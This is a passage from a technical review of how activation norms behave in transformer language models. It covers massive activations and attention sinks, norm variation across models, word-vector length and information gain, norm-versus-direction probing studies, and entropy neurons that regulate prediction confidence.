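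In Llama 2 7B this happens in the second layer's feed-forward sublayer, and in Qwen3 8B in the seventh layer's. The sublayers that follow change the massive coordinates by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than their values, so the values persist through most of the network. Near the end, one or a few sublayers add values of about the same size and opposite sign, which returns the norm to the normal range.

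The model can cancel the massive values in that last step, even though old content is generally hard to cancel, because these values are nearly the same in every text. Training can therefore store the right correction in the weights. A fixed correction would not work for content that varies from text to text.

### How normalisation makes the input nearly constant

An activation with 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 2,000 and the others equal to 1 or −1, has a norm of about 2,001. If the large coordinate were also 1 or −1, the norm would be 64. RMSNorm without its gains divides every coordinate by the root mean square, which is about 31.3 here. The large coordinate becomes about 64, and the others shrink to about 0.03 in size. Without the large coordinate, they would have kept a size of 1.

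The token's ordinary content remains in the residual stream, but the next sublayer receives it at about one thirtieth of its usual strength. Two tokens with the same massive coordinate but unrelated content would have directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.999. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the directions of affected tokens differed before the amplifying sublayer and were almost identical after it.

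The large norm also helps keep the direction constant in later layers. A perpendicular update of length 40 turns an ordinary activation of norm 64 by 32°, but one of norm 2,001 by only about 1°. A tool that discards the norm can still recognise the tokens with the largest norms, because their activations all point the same way.

### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights over the available tokens must add up to 1, so the head cannot attend to nothing. If no earlier token is relevant, it can put most of its weight on an attention sink, a token whose value (the content it supplies) is nearly the same in every text. Attending to a sink moves little content between tokens.

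Tokens with massive activations work well as attention sinks because their normalised activations, and hence their keys, barely vary. In a typical head, these keys occupy only one or two dimensions. Heads that have learned queries closer to these keys than to those of ordinary tokens attend to the sink by default, while in other heads attention follows the content of the text.

To test whether attention sinks depend on massive activations, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, most of them on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common sinks are.

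| Design or training choice | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each update | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function of each coordinate instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, set by the current activation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

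Sinks survived when the largest coordinate was 25 times smaller, and they became much rarer in a model whose largest coordinate was ten times larger. Massive activations are therefore one way to make a sink, and it is the way pre-norm models use. The result for gates supports the idea that sinks serve to switch heads off, because sinks are mostly unnecessary in a model that can turn each head down directly. The last row suggests that sinks mainly help with short contexts, since they largely disappeared when training did not reward predictions early in the text.

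Massive coordinates also appeared without the squaring sublayer, in models with purely linear feed-forward sublayers and in models with attention alone. In these models, they built up over several layers and reached only 600 to 700.

### Removing massive activations from a trained model

A model trained with massive activations may depend on them, even though models trained without them can do just as well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites earlier work in which removing individual weights that produce massive activations severely damaged a language model. The rest of the network has adapted to a nearly constant input at the positions where massive activations occur. Without the large coordinates, the sublayers would instead receive ordinary content at full strength there.

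Removing one coordinate may do little when others can take its place. McClendon and colleagues found that removing any one of the three main massive coordinates in a partly trained Pythia-410M lowered attention to the sink by between 0.004 and 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, roughly three times the sum of the separate effects. A researcher who removes only the largest coordinate and sees little change could therefore wrongly conclude that massive activations are unimportant.

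Training also restores the size of these coordinates after it is disturbed. In a model with 51 million parameters, McClendon and colleagues set the weights that write the largest coordinate to zero, and further training rebuilt it. When they made the coordinate too large, training removed 73% of the excess in the token's root mean square. It removed 71% when they enlarged the top 16 coordinates together by an equivalent amount, but only about 20% when they enlarged a small, randomly chosen coordinate. In this small model, then, training seems to regulate the token's overall size rather than any particular coordinate.

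### The life cycle in training

In the same paper, McClendon and colleagues follow massive activations from their first appearance to the end of training. They trained models with 51, 203 and 380 million parameters and examined saved checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Which coordinates become massive depends on the random seed. Three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their seed had no top coordinates in common. Within each run, these coordinates emerge early. In the main run, the eventual top three were already the largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. The architecture gives the coordinates no fixed meaning, so a list compiled for one model is useless for another, even one with the same architecture.

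Weight decay limits how large the coordinates become. In the model that McClendon and colleagues propose, the push from training weakens as a coordinate grows, in proportion to 1/m, where m is its size. The pull of weight decay strengthens in proportion to λm, where λ is now the decay coefficient. Growth stops when the two balance:

c/m = λm, so m = √(c/λ),

where c is a constant. Four times as much weight decay should therefore halve the peak. When McClendon and colleagues varied the coefficient, the peak scaled with an exponent of −0.51, very close to the −0.5 in this formula. However, they chose the 1/m term to fit these measurements, so the agreement does not confirm the model independently. The larger models of Sun and colleagues provide a rough check. Without weight decay, the largest coordinate was more than three times as large as with it.

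Weight decay also makes the typical coordinate at the sink token shrink later in training. When McClendon and colleagues resumed training from a checkpoint near the peak, the median coordinate kept growing without weight decay. With weight decay, it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% on the usual declining schedule. The largest coordinate levelled off at a constant learning rate. On the usual schedule it shrank even though the weights that write it kept growing, and the paper does not explain why.

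In the last stage, the sink token's norm concentrates in fewer coordinates. In Pythia-410M, the top three coordinates accounted for 55% of the token's squared norm at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training, so its norm came to depend almost entirely on those three. It is still unknown why they stayed large while others that were large early on collapsed, because the forces that McClendon and colleagues measured were similar for both groups.

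### How much norms vary among ordinary tokens

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, makes the spread of norms comparable across models with different scales. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measures it in seven models on ten collections of text, including news, code, fiction and scientific articles. The values below are averages over the collections at a layer three quarters of the way through each model.

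| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 365.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 220.6% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |

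At the last token of the prompt, norms in the Llama and Qwen models fall within a narrow range. A difference of 8% in norm has little effect on how far the next update turns the activation. If the update is at right angles to the activation and its length is a tenth of the average norm, it turns an activation of average norm by 5.7° and one that is 8% longer by 5.3°. The norm could still carry information, because small differences could be systematic.

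Some of the spread probably comes from the kind of token at the end of the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a coefficient of 5.2% on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions that nearly all end the same way, and 13.2% on excerpts from news articles, which can stop at any word.

Gemma's norms vary much more, from 17% on PubMedQA to 88% on scientific articles. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that its "post-norm" design is the cause, although Gemma 2 normalises each update rather than the residual stream. They did not test this by changing the design, so the cause could be something else in the model or its training. In all seven models, norms varied least after the last block, so final activations offer less variation in norm to study than those from the middle of the network.

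The middle column shows the effect of pooling the first token with the rest. If 99 tokens in a 100-token prompt have the same norm and the first token's norm is 30 times as large, the coefficient of variation is 224%. In a 1,000-token prompt, the same first token gives 89%. The pooled figure therefore depends on prompt length and barely reflects variation among ordinary tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's norms vary almost five times as much as Gemma's by the pooled measure, but about a seventh as much at the last prompt token.

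Including the first token can also distort correlations. The model's prediction there is usually uncertain because the token has no context, so large norms could appear to go with uncertain predictions even if the two were unrelated at every other position.

### Which norms can be compared

Raw norms cannot be meaningfully compared between models. Scaling the embeddings and all the updates together leaves the predictions unchanged, so two models with identical behaviour can have very different norms. Norms can also differ between checkpoints of one model, because the scale of activations rises and falls during training. A ratio such as the coefficient of variation cancels the scale, so it can be compared provided that the tokens are of the same kind.

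Within one model, norm comparisons should stay within one layer. In Qwen3-8B, the norm grows sevenfold between layers 9 and 27, an average of 11% per layer. Moving one layer can therefore change the norm by more than the standard deviation between last prompt tokens in Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers who need to combine layers can first divide each norm by its layer's average, although the spread of norms may still differ between layers.

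Sink tokens should be left out, and dropping the first position may not be enough to remove them all. Massive activations concentrate the variance of activations along a single direction, which also distorts the evaluation of sparse autoencoders. Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance along that direction. Dropping the first position reduced it from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so other positions must carry massive activations too.

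The massive coordinates of a trained model are the same from text to text, so a researcher can identify them once and exclude the tokens where they are extreme. Excluding every token with an unusually large norm would also remove these tokens, but it would discard some of the variation under study. Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms at the first few prompt positions differ from those further on, and that in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, norms vary far more among generated tokens than among last prompt tokens. Even after the extreme tokens are excluded, a comparison between groups such as correct and incorrect answers should therefore use tokens at matching places in the text.

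## What can be decoded from the norm alone, and what from the direction alone?

In seven language models from 2024, the direction of an activation was enough to separate true statements from false ones, praise from criticism, and toxic comments from harmless ones. The norm alone was little better than guessing on these tasks, but it can carry other information. Word vectors are longer for words with distinctive contexts, averaged activations from an older model are shorter for sentences with words out of order, and a very large norm often marks a token with a special role.

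### Word vectors and importance

The belief that a vector's length shows importance predates the transformer. It comes from work on word vectors, which give each word one vector that stays the same in every sentence. Word2vec, a program from 2013, makes these vectors by training a small network to predict which words occur near each other. Words that appear near similar words tend to have vectors that point in similar directions, so most users compare word vectors by cosine similarity and ignore their lengths.

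Schakel and Wilson (2015), in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, studied what a word vector's length adds to its direction. They trained 100-dimensional vectors on the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 theoretical physics preprints and compared each vector's length with the word's frequency.

| Word | Occurrences | Length of vector |
|---|---|---|
| october | 11 | 3.8 |
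| june | 73 | 6.0 |
| may | 2,229 | 2.2 |
| black | 6,011 | 3.2 |
| theory | 27,702 | 1.9 |
| the | 257,866 | 1.5 |

Month names in this corpus nearly always date a conference or summer school. Since their context is fixed, their vectors get longer with frequency. "May" occurs far more often but has a much shorter vector, because it is usually a verb and appears in many different contexts. Each occurrence pulls a word's vector towards that occurrence's context, and pulls in different directions partly cancel. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (1, 0) has length 1, while the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) has length 0.71.

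Schakel and Wilson proposed the length of a word's vector, together with the word's frequency, as a measure of its significance. Length separates proper nouns, which have long vectors, from function words such as "the" and "of". But it captures how distinctive a word's contexts are, which is not quite the same as importance. Their corpus is mainly about gauge theory, quantum fields and strings, yet the vectors for "gauge" and "string" have lengths of only 2.1 and 2.3. The vector for "inflation", a term from general relativity, has a length of 4.6, although general relativity is a side topic.

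### Information gain

Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, gave this distinctiveness an exact definition and derived its link to length. Let p(j | i) be the probability that a word picked at random from the neighbourhood of word i is word j, and let p(j) be the overall frequency of j. The information gain of word i is

KL(i) = Σⱼ p(j | i) · log( p(j | i) / p(j) ).

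This information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the presence of word i does not change the probabilities of the words around it. In a 17-million-word English corpus, "the" has an information gain of 0.04, and "dicrostonyx", a genus of lemmings, has 10.3.

The derivation starts from how word2vec works. The version that Oyama and colleagues study gives word i a word vector aᵢ and gives every possible neighbour j a context vector bⱼ. A perfectly trained model satisfies

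p(j | i) = ν · q(j) · exp(aᵢ · bⱼ),

where q is a fixed distribution of random words that the model learns to tell apart from real neighbours, and ν is the number of random words per real one. For p(j | i) to depart far from the average, some of the products aᵢ · bⱼ must be large, and a short vector cannot produce large products.

To make this quantitative, let a₀ be the vector for which the model predicts the overall word frequencies. Expanding the divergence around a₀ and keeping terms up to the second order gives

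2 · KL(i) ≈ (aᵢ − a₀)ᵀ G (aᵢ − a₀),

where G is the covariance matrix of the context vectors, weighted by word frequency. Oyama and colleagues show that the average word vector ā can stand in for a₀. If we then define ãᵢ = G^½ (aᵢ − ā), the right-hand side is the squared length of ãᵢ:

2 · KL(i) ≈ ‖ãᵢ‖².

The approximation is accurate for words that shift the odds slightly and less so for words that shift them a lot. Suppose there are only two context words, equally common, with one-dimensional context vectors 1 and −1, so that G = 1 and a₀ = 0. A word that makes the first context word 60% likely has a vector of 0.20. Its squared length is 0.041, and twice its information gain is 0.040. A word that makes the first context word 90% likely has a squared length of 1.21, but twice its information gain is only 0.74.

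The result strictly applies to vectors that have been centred and rescaled by G. The raw squared length follows the same rule only if the average vector is short and G stretches all directions about equally. In practice, raw squared length still tracked information gain well. Among the 1,820 words that occur more than 1,000 times, a straight line relating the two accounted for 83% of the variance (R² = 0.83). For two simpler measures, the rarity of the word and the entropy of its neighbours, R² was about 0.4.

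Rare words have high information gain and squared length partly by chance. A word that occurs ten times has at most 200 neighbours within ten words on either side, too few to match the frequencies of a large vocabulary even if the word were scattered at random. Oyama and colleagues estimated this effect for information gain by shuffling the corpus, then subtracted it. For squared length, they subtracted a low value typical of words with similar frequency. After this correction, squared length ranked a random proper noun above a random verb 84% of the time, up from 66%. Its accuracy in identifying the more general of two words, such as "cat" over "munchkin" (a breed of cat), rose from 59% to 69%.

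The amount of training can also distort vector lengths. In the physics corpus, vectors grew longer with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then shorter. Schakel and Wilson attribute the rise to the consistent use of rare words. Oyama and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger corpus after 10 training passes, but after 100 passes it disappeared and the linear relationship with information gain emerged. They conclude that the vectors of rare words are short at first because they are not yet fully trained. This seems the better explanation because it accounts for why the rise disappears. It implies that some of the differences in length that people have attributed to a word's significance reflected how much training its vector had received.

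### From word vectors to activations

The length of a word vector aᵢ directly affects the model's predictions because the model multiplies aᵢ with the context vectors without normalising it first. Doubling aᵢ therefore doubles every product and makes the predicted probabilities more extreme. A pre-norm transformer normalises the final activation before computing the logits, so doubling that activation does not double the logits.

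Oyama and colleagues extend their theory to language models by applying it to the vector that the unembedding multiplies. In Llama 2, that vector is the output of the final RMSNorm, √d · g ⊙ u, where u is the direction of the final residual-stream activation h and g is the vector of gains. Its length varies between tokens because the gains weight some coordinates more than others, but it depends only on u. So even if the theory held perfectly, it would show that u encodes information gain and nothing about ‖h‖.

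The fit is also much weaker than for word vectors. On 2,000 sentences, Oyama and colleagues compared the information gain of each prediction with the squared distance from the least informative vector in the sample. R² was 0.56 for RoBERTa, 0.18 for BERT, 0.11 for Llama 2 and 0.05 for GPT-2. Rescaling by G, which the theory requires, raised R² to 0.43 for GPT-2 and barely changed it for Llama 2, but lowered it to 0.20 for RoBERTa and to almost zero for BERT.

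They nevertheless conclude that an approximately linear relationship holds, partly because the cosine similarity between the two lists was between 0.81 and 0.98. Cosine similarity is a poor guide here because both lists contain only positive numbers. Two unrelated lists whose values vary by 30% around their means would have a cosine similarity of about 0.92.

Other parts of the argument have no counterpart inside a transformer. A word vector summarises every occurrence of a word, while an activation belongs to a single occurrence. A link between a word vector's length and the word's significance would therefore not show which tokens matter in a given sentence. Activations in the middle of the network also hold content that later tokens will use but that hardly affects the next prediction. The model does not turn these activations directly into probabilities, so the matrix G is undefined for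 them.

A separate line of work measures the importance of individual tokens by the length of their contributions to attention updates, rather than the length of the residual-stream activation. An attention sublayer's update for token i is a sum of contributions, one from each token j that token i can attend to. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) takes the norm of each contribution as the influence of token j on token i. A token with 20% of the attention and a value vector of length 10 makes a contribution of length 2, while a token with 80% of the attention and a value vector of length 1 makes one of length 0.8. The paper extends this method to the feed-forward sublayers in BERT-type models, GPT-2 and OPT, and finds that these sublayers also change which tokens have the most influence.

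The norm of an activation and the norm of a contribution can lead to opposite conclusions. Attention sinks rank highest by activation norm ‖h‖, although they supply almost no content to other tokens. Contribution norms can also mislead, because contributions can cancel. For example, (5, 0) and (−5, 0) both have norm 5, but their sum is zero.

### Probing with noise

A researcher who wants to know what the norm contains can destroy the direction and test what remains. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, did this for GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, and for BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. They represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors or, for BERT, of its final-layer activations. Then they trained a small neural network to predict ten linguistic properties under different conditions:

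- To destroy the direction, they replaced each sentence vector with a vector of random numbers and scaled it to the original norm.
- To destroy the norm, they kept the direction and gave the vector a random norm from the range that occurs in the data.
- To destroy both, they combined the two procedures, as a check that nothing else leaked through.

They repeated every training run 50 times to distinguish small effects from chance. The table shows AUCs for the properties they concluded the norm contains information about, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

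| Model and property | Intact vector | Random norm | Random direction | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe: sentence length | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.548 | 0.500 |
| GloVe: main constituents of the sentence | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.533 | 0.500 |
| GloVe: depth of the syntax tree | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.514 | 0.501 |
| GloVe: which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.504 | 0.500 |
| BERT: two neighbouring words swapped | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.556 | 0.497 |
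| BERT: one noun or verb replaced | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.527 | 0.500 |
| BERT: main constituents of the sentence | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.509 | 0.500 |

For the other properties, including verb tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, they found nothing in the norm of either model. Where they did find something, the scores are only slightly above chance. These scores probably understate what the norm contains, because the network wasn't given the norm as a number and had to learn to compute it from hundreds of random coordinates.

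Klubička and Kelleher's correlations allow a better estimate. The norm of BERT's sentence vector correlated at −0.32 with whether two words were swapped. If both classes are equally common and their norms are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold on the norm would have an AUC of about 0.69, well above the 0.556 in the table. For replaced words, where the correlation was −0.23, the estimate is about 0.63, nearly as high as the 0.640 that the network achieved with the intact vector.

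A sentence vector, the average of the sentence's activations, is shorter when words have been swapped or replaced. Averaging explains this more simply than Klubička and Kelleher's suggestion that BERT uses the norm to encode words that do not fit their context. BERT normalises after each addition, so the norms of its individual activations hardly vary. The average of several vectors of length L has length L · √c, where c is the average cosine similarity over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself. If c falls from 0.49 to 0.36, the average shrinks from 0.7L to 0.6L. A shorter sentence vector therefore means that the activations point in more varied directions, and the odd word affects the norm of the average through those directions.

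Averaging also explains the result for sentence length in GloVe. The norm of the average of n unrelated vectors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so if the word vectors were unrelated, the average for a 16-word sentence would have half the norm of the average for a 4-word sentence. This would happen with almost any word vectors, whether or not training had stored anything in their norms.

Klubička and Kelleher also mention Hewitt and Manning (2019), who related a squared length in BERT to a word's depth in the syntax tree. Hewitt and Manning measured that length after applying a learned linear map to the activation, which can stretch some directions and shrink others to zero. For example, if the map kept one coordinate and deleted the rest, the length would be the absolute value of that coordinate. Such results are about particular directions and should not count as evidence that the ordinary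 norm encodes syntax.

### What the direction already contains

Giving BERT's sentence vectors a random norm changed the scores by no more than 0.004 for any of the ten properties. GloVe's scores fell slightly more, by up to 0.011, but they fell by similar amounts for properties that the norm does not encode, so Klubička and Kelleher attribute the losses to the added noise. The norm contains information about swapped words, but a probe does just as well without the norm, so the direction must contain that information too.

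The appendix of *Probing with Noise* gives more direct evidence of this. The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. Vectors scaled to an ordinary (L2) length of 1 can still differ in L1 norm. For example, (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1, and (0.6, 0.8) has an L1 norm of 1.4. After this scaling, the L1 norm measures how evenly a vector's direction is spread over the coordinates. For GloVe vectors, the L1 norm's correlation with sentence length was −0.73 before scaling and −0.70 after. For BERT vectors, its correlation with swapped words strengthened from −0.39 to −0.44.

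In GloVe, a likely reason is that all word vectors share a common component. Averaging many words cancels what they don't share, so the vectors of long sentences shrink and turn towards the common component. The common component acts as the fixed reference from the earlier ruler example, so the direction also contains information that seems to belong to the norm.

Klubička and Kelleher took the L1 result as a reason to randomise norms instead of dividing by them. Randomising weakened the correlation with the L1 norm, to −0.10 for swapped words. But rescaling a vector to a random norm changes neither its direction nor the ratio of its L1 norm to its L2 norm, so any probe that computes this ratio can still recover the information. Neither randomising nor dividing can remove information from the vector if its direction also encodes it.

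### Truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity

Aparin and Gaintseva tested the same question on pre-norm transformers and their relatives. They trained linear probes on residual-stream activations from the same seven models whose norms they measured. For each concept, one probe received the raw activation h, another h/‖h‖, and a third only ‖h‖. The datasets were TruthfulQA (true and false answers to questions that invite misconceptions), SST-2 and IMDB (favourable and unfavourable film reviews), and CivilComments (toxic and harmless online comments). The first three columns of figures below average the accuracies in the paper's appendix over the seven models.

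| Dataset | Raw activation | Unit length | Norm only | Norm only, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% | 50.5–57.9% |
| SST-2 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% | 45.2–53.4% |
| CivilComments | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% | 46.6–56.8% |
| IMDB | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% | 47.9–55.1% |

Scaling activations to unit length changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points in each of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, and raised it about as often as it lowered it. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, scored 92.0% on SST-2 with raw activations, 92.5% with unit-length ones and 45.2% with the norm alone.

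For most of these models, raw and unit-length probes were almost certain to perform similarly, because norms in the Llama and Qwen models vary so little at the last prompt token that dividing by them hardly changes the data beyond its overall scale. Gemma-2-9B-it is a harder test because its norms vary much more. Its probe accuracy changed the most, falling by 0.9 points on IMDB and CivilComments and rising by 0.8 on TruthfulQA, but these changes are still small. Its probes were also the least accurate on every dataset, at between 58% and 75% with raw activations.

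Linear probes make the comparison less sensitive still. A probe with weights w and constant b answers yes if

w · h + b > 0, which is the same as w · u > −b / ‖h‖.

If the probe's bias b is zero, it gives the same answer for h and its direction u. Otherwise, the norm only moves the threshold. A linear probe cannot compute ‖h‖ from the coordinates of h, so a probe on raw activations might fail to use information in the norm. The result shows that a linear probe can read these concepts from the direction, but it is weaker evidence that the norm would add nothing.

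The norm-only probes test that more directly, and most of them scored close to 50%. TruthfulQA may be an exception, since the probes for all seven models scored above 50% there, and the one for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 57.9%. These seven results are not independent, because they come from the same questions, and true and false answers might differ superficially, such as in length or last word. Aparin and Gaintseva give no error margins for these figures, but with 500 test examples, accuracy would vary by about 2 points from chance alone.

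### What a norm-only probe can miss

A linear probe with a single number as input can only set one threshold. Suppose true statements had norms between 90 and 110, while half of the false statements had a norm of 80 and the other half a norm of 120. The norm would separate the two groups perfectly, but even the best threshold would misclassify half of the false statements. A decision tree or a histogram of each group's norms would reveal the pattern.

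Some information can be decoded only from the norm and direction together. Suppose activations have a norm of 5 or 10 and point either towards or away from some direction w, with all four combinations equally common. If the label is "yes" only for short activations that point towards w and long ones that point away, the norm alone predicts it 50% of the time, as does the direction alone, but together they predict it perfectly. Real networks are unlikely to contain such a clean case, but a weaker version is plausible. If a label depended on the absolute strength of a feature, ‖h‖ cos θ, the angle alone would predict it imprecisely, and adding the norm would improve the prediction even if the norm alone predicted little.

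Comparing a probe on u alone with one on both u and ‖h‖ would detect this, provided the second probe can multiply its inputs. A regression of ‖h‖ on u within one layer would show how much of the norm can be predicted from the direction. If a flexible predictor recovered nearly all of the norm, dropping the norm would lose little information, even about properties that correlate strongly with it. The regression should exclude attention sinks because their shared direction would inflate the fit.

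The choice of concepts also limits the conclusion. Favourable and unfavourable reviews have similar lengths, use similar vocabulary and often end with the same kind of token, so there is little reason to expect their norms to differ. Position, token type and frequency are more likely to be decodable from the norm, because the known mechanisms that change norms act on them.

### Position, frequency and special roles

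Position affects the norm mainly at the start of a text, where the first token's norm often stands out from the rest. Aparin and Gaintseva found that, in most of the instruction-tuned models, the average norm at a given layer was nearly the same at every position among generated tokens. The norm is therefore a poor guide to how far into an answer a token is.

Work on word vectors gives a reason to look for a link between token frequency and the norm, but it does not predict the result for activations. The embedding makes up a large part of the activation only in the early layers, so any link that comes from the embedding's length should be strongest there. Delimiters complicate the test because full stops and line breaks are among the most frequent tokens and also among the few that develop massive activations. Including them could make frequent tokens appear to have larger norms on average,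 even if frequency had no relation to the norm among ordinary words.

In transformers that process images, the norm can clearly mark a token's role. These models cut an image into small square patches and treat each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) found that about 2% of patches in DINOv2, an image model from Meta, had norms roughly ten times those of the others. These high-norm patches were mostly in plain background areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours and the model can do without it.

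Linear probes were worse at predicting a patch's position and pixels from the patches with long activations than from ordinary patches, but better at predicting what the whole image showed. The model seemed to use these patches to store information about the entire image. When Darcet and colleagues gave the model a few extra tokens that belonged to no part of the image, the unusually long patch activations disappeared and the extra tokens took over this storage role.

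High-norm patches and attention sinks both occur where the token's own content matters little. But sinks have nearly the same activations in every text, while the activations of high-norm patches differ from image to image and carry a good deal of information. A large norm identifies both as unusual tokens, but only their directions show what they contain.

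## Does the norm show confidence or reasoning effort?

In a pre-norm transformer, the norm of the final activation cannot by itself show how confident a prediction is, because the last normalisation removes it. Some neurons do change the model's confidence by lengthening the final activation along directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. The prediction changes because this also changes the activation's direction. The evidence that norms track reasoning effort is weaker. Norms tend to be larger when a model reasons step by step, but the experiments do not rule out that the kind of text, the depth of the layer or the content of the tokens explains the difference.

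"Confidence" has at least two meanings here. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) separates uncertainty, the spread of a model's predictions, from confidence, the model's belief that its answer is correct. Output entropy measures the spread of the next-token probabilities. It is 0 if one token has all the probability and 1 bit if two tokens have half each. Uncertainty does not determine confidence. A model asked for an opinion may have high entropy only because it could word the same view in many ways, and a model can give the same wrong answer to a maths question every time.

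### Neurons that write where the unembedding hardly reads

A feed-forward sublayer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the normalised activation, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the sublayer's update. Neurons in the last layer feed straight into the final normalisation and the unembedding, so we would expect a useful neuron there to raise or lower the logits of particular tokens.

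Researchers studying GPT-2 noticed a few last-layer neurons with unusually long output vectors that add nearly the same amount to every logit, which by itself leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. Weight decay penalises long vectors, so training would probably have shrunk these if they did nothing. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these neurons, known as entropy neurons, affect the output.

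GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix maps 768 coordinates to 50,257 logits. Its singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how strongly the matrix stretches them, shows that about a dozen directions barely affect any logit. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions, so their output increases the activation's norm with almost no direct effect on the logits.

To see the effect, split the final activation into a readable part r and an unread part n at right angles to it, so that h = r + n. In a model with RMSNorm, if W is the unembedding with the normalisation's gains folded in,

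logits = √d · W r / ‖h‖, where ‖h‖ = √(‖r‖² + ‖n‖²).

The unread part drops out of the numerator but still adds to the denominator. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and that a readable part of length 10 on its own produces a gap of 5 between their logits. Lengthening the unread part has this effect:

| Length of unread part | Norm | Readable share | Logit gap | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
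| 0 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 14.1 | 0.71 | 3.54 | 97.2% |
| 20 | 22.4 | 0.45 | 2.24 | 90.3% |
| 30 | 31.6 | 0.32 | 1.58 | 82.9% |

All the logits shrink by the same factor, so the most likely token stays the same but its probability falls. Raising the sampling temperature has the same effect.

The gap depends on the readable share, ‖r‖/‖h‖, not on the norm. An activation of norm 14.1 with no unread part would again give a probability of 99.3%, as would one of norm 1,000. Scaling the activation to unit length preserves the readable share, because that share is the length of the readable part of the direction u.

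A tool that keeps only the activation's direction therefore keeps this confidence signal, as long as it reproduces the activation's components along the few directions that the unembedding ignores. If a tool rebuilt only the readable part of the activation in the table's second row and put it back into the network, the top probability would rise from 97.2% to 99.3%, whatever the rebuilt vector's length.

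### Separating the two routes to the output

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by setting one neuron at a time to its average value and measuring how much the model's loss changed. They tested each neuron twice, once letting the final LayerNorm recompute its scale from the altered activation and once holding the scale at its original value. With the scale held fixed, the neuron could affect the output only through the part of its contribution that the unembedding maps to logits.

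In the example above, removing the unread part of length 10 raises the gap from 3.54 to 5 if the scale is recomputed, but leaves it at 3.54 if the scale is held at its original value. The difference between the two results measures how much of a neuron's effect passes through the normalisation.

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the two versions gave similar results for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. They differed substantially for six entropy neurons, some of which kept only a small fraction of their effect when the scale was fixed. The normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

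The results of freezing the scale also suggest that entropy neurons in models like GPT-2 would lose most of their influence if the final normalisation divided every token's activation by the same constant. The unread part of the activation would no longer shrink the logits, so the model would need another way to adjust its confidence from token to token.

A neuron whose main effect is on confidence need not work through the norm. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change the logits directly, in proportion to how common each token is. When Pythia-410M is uncertain, its predictions move closer to the overall token frequencies, and these token frequency neurons help control how close. One of them lowers the model's confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This is the opposite of what one would expect, and it suggests that the model otherwise predicts common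 tokens more often than their frequency justifies.

### When the model lowers its own confidence

Lower confidence can reduce the average loss if the model is sometimes wrong. In the two-token example, lengthening the unread part from 0 to 10 raises the loss from 0.007 to 0.029 when the favoured token is correct, but lowers it from 5.01 to 3.56 when that token is wrong. The average loss therefore falls if the favoured token is wrong more than about 1.5% of the time.

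On real text, the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss on correct predictions and prevents very large losses on confident mistakes. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicted that "Mes" would continue with "otherapy", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss on that mistake.

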